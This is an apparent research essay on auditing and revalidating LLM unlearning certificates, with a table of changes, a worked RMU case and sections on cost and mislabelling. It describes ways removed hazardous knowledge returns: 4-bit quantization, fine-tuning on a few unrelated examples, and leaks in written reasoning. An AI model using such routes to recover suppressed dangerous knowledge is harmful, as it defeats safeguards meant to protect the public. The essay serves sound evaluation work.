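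Some of these models did not return to their original scores after rounding, so rounding doesn't simply erase small changes. This is likely because a few weights lie close to a rounding boundary. A change one-hundredth as wide as the gap between rounding levels has roughly a 1% chance of pushing a weight across a boundary, which moves the weight by the whole gap. Over billions of weights, these jumps add up on average to about the original change, plus considerable noise. Small updates therefore make unlearning fragile under rounding but don't guarantee that it fails.

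Some unlearning methods still work well after quantization. *KUDA* (2026), which alters a model's internal representations, kept its forgetting scores close to their full-precision values at 8 and 4 bits but lost some general ability at 4 bits. Wang, Deng and colleagues simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning. On the news benchmark, this lowered the 4-bit score of the gradient-ascent model from 50.9 to 33.0 with the quantization software from their main experiments. With two other 4-bit formats, the scores were 36.9 and 37.9. A certificate should therefore name the format as well as the number of bits.

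The effect of numerical precision may also depend on model size. Sadhu and colleagues argue that the largest change per weight that leaves other abilities intact shrinks with the square root of the number of weights. If so, a model with ten times as many weights would have changes about a third as large, which rounding would erase more easily. Nobody has verified this beyond 8 billion parameters.

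### Reasoning, deletion size and later training

Reasoning models need their own tests. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and used another language model to grade its written reasoning on WMDP questions. RMU seemed to work when judged by the final answers, but on 19.7% of the questions the reasoning included relevant facts, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer. The figure probably overstates the leak, since a model that is guessing will sometimes rule out a wrong option. On a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, NPO reduced accuracy to zero on three tests of mathematics and science. An auditor who measured retained utility with MMLU alone might miss such a loss of reasoning ability.

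A working recipe can also fail when the forget set grows. When Sun and colleagues removed five people instead of one, the models kept more about the removed people in 16 of 20 comparisons, which covered five models and four kinds of question. Two of the other comparisons were unchanged and two improved. Yüce and colleagues had problems when they reused settings on a smaller deletion than the one they had tuned for. Any forget set outside the tested sizes should therefore trigger revalidation.

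Further training after unlearning is the best-documented danger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the removed information. The main counterexample is JensUn, the method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts*. After unlearning with JensUn, the model's accuracy on the forgotten facts stayed at 3%, whether it was then trained on unrelated data or on the retain set. But this required 400 steps of unlearning, twice the default, so a certificate that recorded only the method's name would not guarantee the same result.

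### A table of changes

The table sets out what each change calls for in addition to the standard tests of the finished model.

| Change | Evidence that it matters | Strength of the evidence | Additional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size within the tested range, same family | Sun and colleagues' middle-sized model often kept the most | Moderate; vision-language models and invented people | Retune the settings at the new size |
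| Size beyond the tested range | RMU became relatively cheaper to undo as Rathi and Radford's models grew | Good up to 1.8 billion parameters; almost none above 13 billion | Run the whole pipeline at release size, with a retuned attack and a reference adjusted for size |
| Dense to mixture-of-experts | Standard methods destroyed much general ability in the models of Zhuang and colleagues | Fairly strong; two research groups, but no pair of models that differ only in architecture | Validate as a new pipeline; compare expert use before and after; repeat the questions with the original routing forced |
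| Added reasoning training | RMU left target knowledge in the written reasoning | Moderate; one research group | Grade the reasoning; test reasoning ability; retest if this training follows removal |
| Refreshed corpus | Krishnan and colleagues found frequent facts harder to remove; Xiang and colleagues found that removal rarely carries over between languages | Indirect; nobody has changed only the corpus | Count target text, remeasure the filter's errors, rebuild the forget set, and ask in every major language of the corpus |
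| Larger forget set | More remained in 16 of Sun and colleagues' 20 comparisons | Moderate; one benchmark | Retune and repeat at the new deletion size |
| Further training after removal | Ordinary instruction data restored most of the lost knowledge in Klochkov's experiment | Strong for standard methods; a few resist | Retest each trained version, and give a reference model the same training |
| Lower numerical precision | 4-bit rounding undid most of the unlearning on news articles | Strong at 4 bits for some methods at 7 to 8 billion parameters; little effect at 8 bits | Repeat the questions at every precision and format on offer, with references at the same precision |

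The corpus entry has the weakest direct evidence, but that doesn't make a refreshed corpus a minor change. Developers change the corpus in almost every new generation of models, and existing experiments give several reasons to expect problems.

### Testing only the smallest and largest models

Bracketing, or testing only the smallest and largest models, would save a developer most of the work on a family with many sizes. It is safe if results rise or fall steadily with size, because the worst result must then be at one end. Sun and colleagues tested three versions of one removal method with three kinds of question, which asked for a person's details, the person's identity, or a conclusion from several clues. In eight of these nine combinations, results did not change steadily with size, and the 4-billion-parameter model kept more about the removed people than both the 2-billion and the 8-billion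 models.

Suppose a model had to score below 50% on the identity questions to pass. With the version that updates only the vision weights, the smallest model would have passed with 36.4% and the largest with 15.5%, but the middle one would have failed with 55.5%.

Testing only the smallest and largest models can miss the worst result even if that middle model is not unusual. If size made no difference and results varied independently from model to model, each of six sizes would be equally likely to be the worst, so testing only the two ends would miss it two times in three.

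Bracketing is easier to justify for a measure with a clear trend. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the amount of training needed to undo RMU, as a share of pretraining, fell as the models grew, so the largest model was the worst case. A developer could use such a trend to explore fewer settings at each size, but it would still have to test every model it releases.

### A worked case

Suppose an auditor has certified an RMU pipeline for removing knowledge of biological weapons from a 7-billion-parameter dense model. The developer now wants to apply the pipeline to a mixture-of-experts model with 70 billion parameters, about 7 billion of which process each token. The new model was trained on a newer, more multilingual corpus, and the developer plans to publish its weights.

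The developer and the auditor would probably first disagree about the model's size. Its total parameter count has grown tenfold, but the number of parameters that process each token hasn't grown, and a developer that wanted a lighter class would cite the per-token count. The auditor should use whichever count gives the larger change, because the knowledge may lie in any of the experts.

In any case, the architecture has changed, and the strictest class applies when several changes are made together. As Reynolds argues, even a developer with good evidence for each change separately would have none for the combination. The auditor should therefore treat this as a new pipeline.

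The definition of the target knowledge, the assumed attacker and the rule for setting pass marks can carry over from the old validation. The old questions can too, if the new model answers them well before unlearning. The scale c, the layer, the learning rates, the retain set, the probes and the attack settings have to be chosen again.

The developer would start with the corpus, counting how often the target text appears, checking by hand a sample of what its filter passed and rejected, and extending the forget set to the new languages.

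The developer would then work out a recipe on a smaller mixture-of-experts model of the same design. Plain RMU has a poor record on this architecture, so the developer would also try methods that train only selected experts. Before running the chosen recipe on the 70-billion-parameter model, it would write down the scores it expects.

Suppose the original model answers 72% of the biology questions correctly, and the unlearned model must score 31% or lower to pass. It scores 27% at 16 bits and 29% with the original routing forced, and it loses one point on MMLU. After rounding to 4 bits, it scores 39%.

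The whole release therefore fails, even if the developer publishes only the 16-bit weights, because many users would round them to 4 bits themselves to reduce their size from about 140 gigabytes to 35. If the developer offered the model only through its own interface at 16 bits, the auditor could still certify that configuration, provided it passed the remaining tests.

The developer might then switch to a method that allows for rounding and run the pipeline again. The auditor would need fresh questions for the second attempt, because the old ones influenced the choice of method. If everything passes, including the retraining attack, the auditor can certify this model. The evidence for the pipeline would then come from two models, a dense one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts one with 70 billion. It would not cover a dense model with 70 billion parameters, or mixture-of-experts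 models of sizes in between.

### Cost

The compute required is a strong objection to training a same-size reference model, but a fairly weak one to running the tests. O'Brien and colleagues used an attack with 300 million tokens. Running it at six learning rates with three random seeds each takes 5.4 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of the pretraining for a model trained on a trillion tokens. Training a same-size reference model on filtered data takes about as much compute as pretraining itself. Smaller reference models would take less, but would require some extrapolation.

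The objection is stronger for a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model, because half a per cent of the pretraining compute could cost more than its whole budget. The original developer could help by testing typical kinds of fine-tuning before release and publishing the results, so that the smaller company only has to rerun the test questions.

### Pressure to call a change minor

If changes are sorted into classes, a developer has an incentive to choose a low one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that reassesses later versions of a model only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The developer makes that judgement itself, and a model with shallow unlearning would show neither. The paper gave this developer 10% for how often it tests.

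Developers can also weaken the triggers themselves. *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks. One of its cases is Anthropic's switch in February 2026 from a compute trigger to regular Risk Reports. The announcement gave the new schedule but omitted the removal of the old trigger. A certificate should therefore state its own triggers rather than refer to the developer's current policy.

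Three safeguards would make mislabelling harder. The auditor could assign the class and treat a change as minor only if the developer shows that it is. The developer could predict the new scores before testing, and a result well outside the prediction would move the change to a higher class. The auditor could also fully test a random one in five changes labelled minor, which would give a developer that mislabelled three changes about a 49% chance of facing at least one full test.

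Revalidation triggers don't work if outsiders can't tell that a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether a provider names the exact version it evaluated, whether outsiders can match the model in use to a published safety evaluation, and whether the provider repeats that evaluation after an update. An unlearning certificate could meet the first two conditions by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which would change if the weights were retrained or rounded.

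### Small changes that add up

A series of small changes can pass every test and still end far from the certified model. Suppose each new version may score at most 3 points higher on the removed subject than the version before. Ignoring sampling error, five updates that each add 2.5 points would all pass, raising the score from 26% to 38.5%. If the auditor instead compared each version with the certified model, the second update would fail because it would be 5 points above the starting score. FDA's rule for tablets also uses a fixed baseline.

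The amount of training needed to relearn what was removed changes with model size. The auditor could therefore set a permitted ratio between that amount for the unlearned model and for a filtered model of the same size, and apply the same ratio to every later model.

Small changes can also interact. A model might pass after fine-tuning or rounding alone but fail after both. Testing the released configuration covers the combination the developer ships, but not every combination that users of published weights might create. For open models, the auditor would have to choose a few likely combinations, such as instruction tuning followed by 4-bit rounding.

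### Changes that nobody listed

A list of triggers covers only the failures people already know about. An auditor who wrote one before Zhang, Wang and colleagues published their 2024 results on quantization would probably have left out numerical precision. One precaution is to place any unlisted change in the strictest class until the developer shows it belongs in a lower one.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, as well as after major changes and whenever someone identifies a potential risk that the original assessment did not anticipate. Repeating the old tests on unchanged weights would add almost nothing, because a stored model doesn't degrade. But people learn new ways to attack it, so a scheduled reassessment should use the strongest attacks published since the last one.
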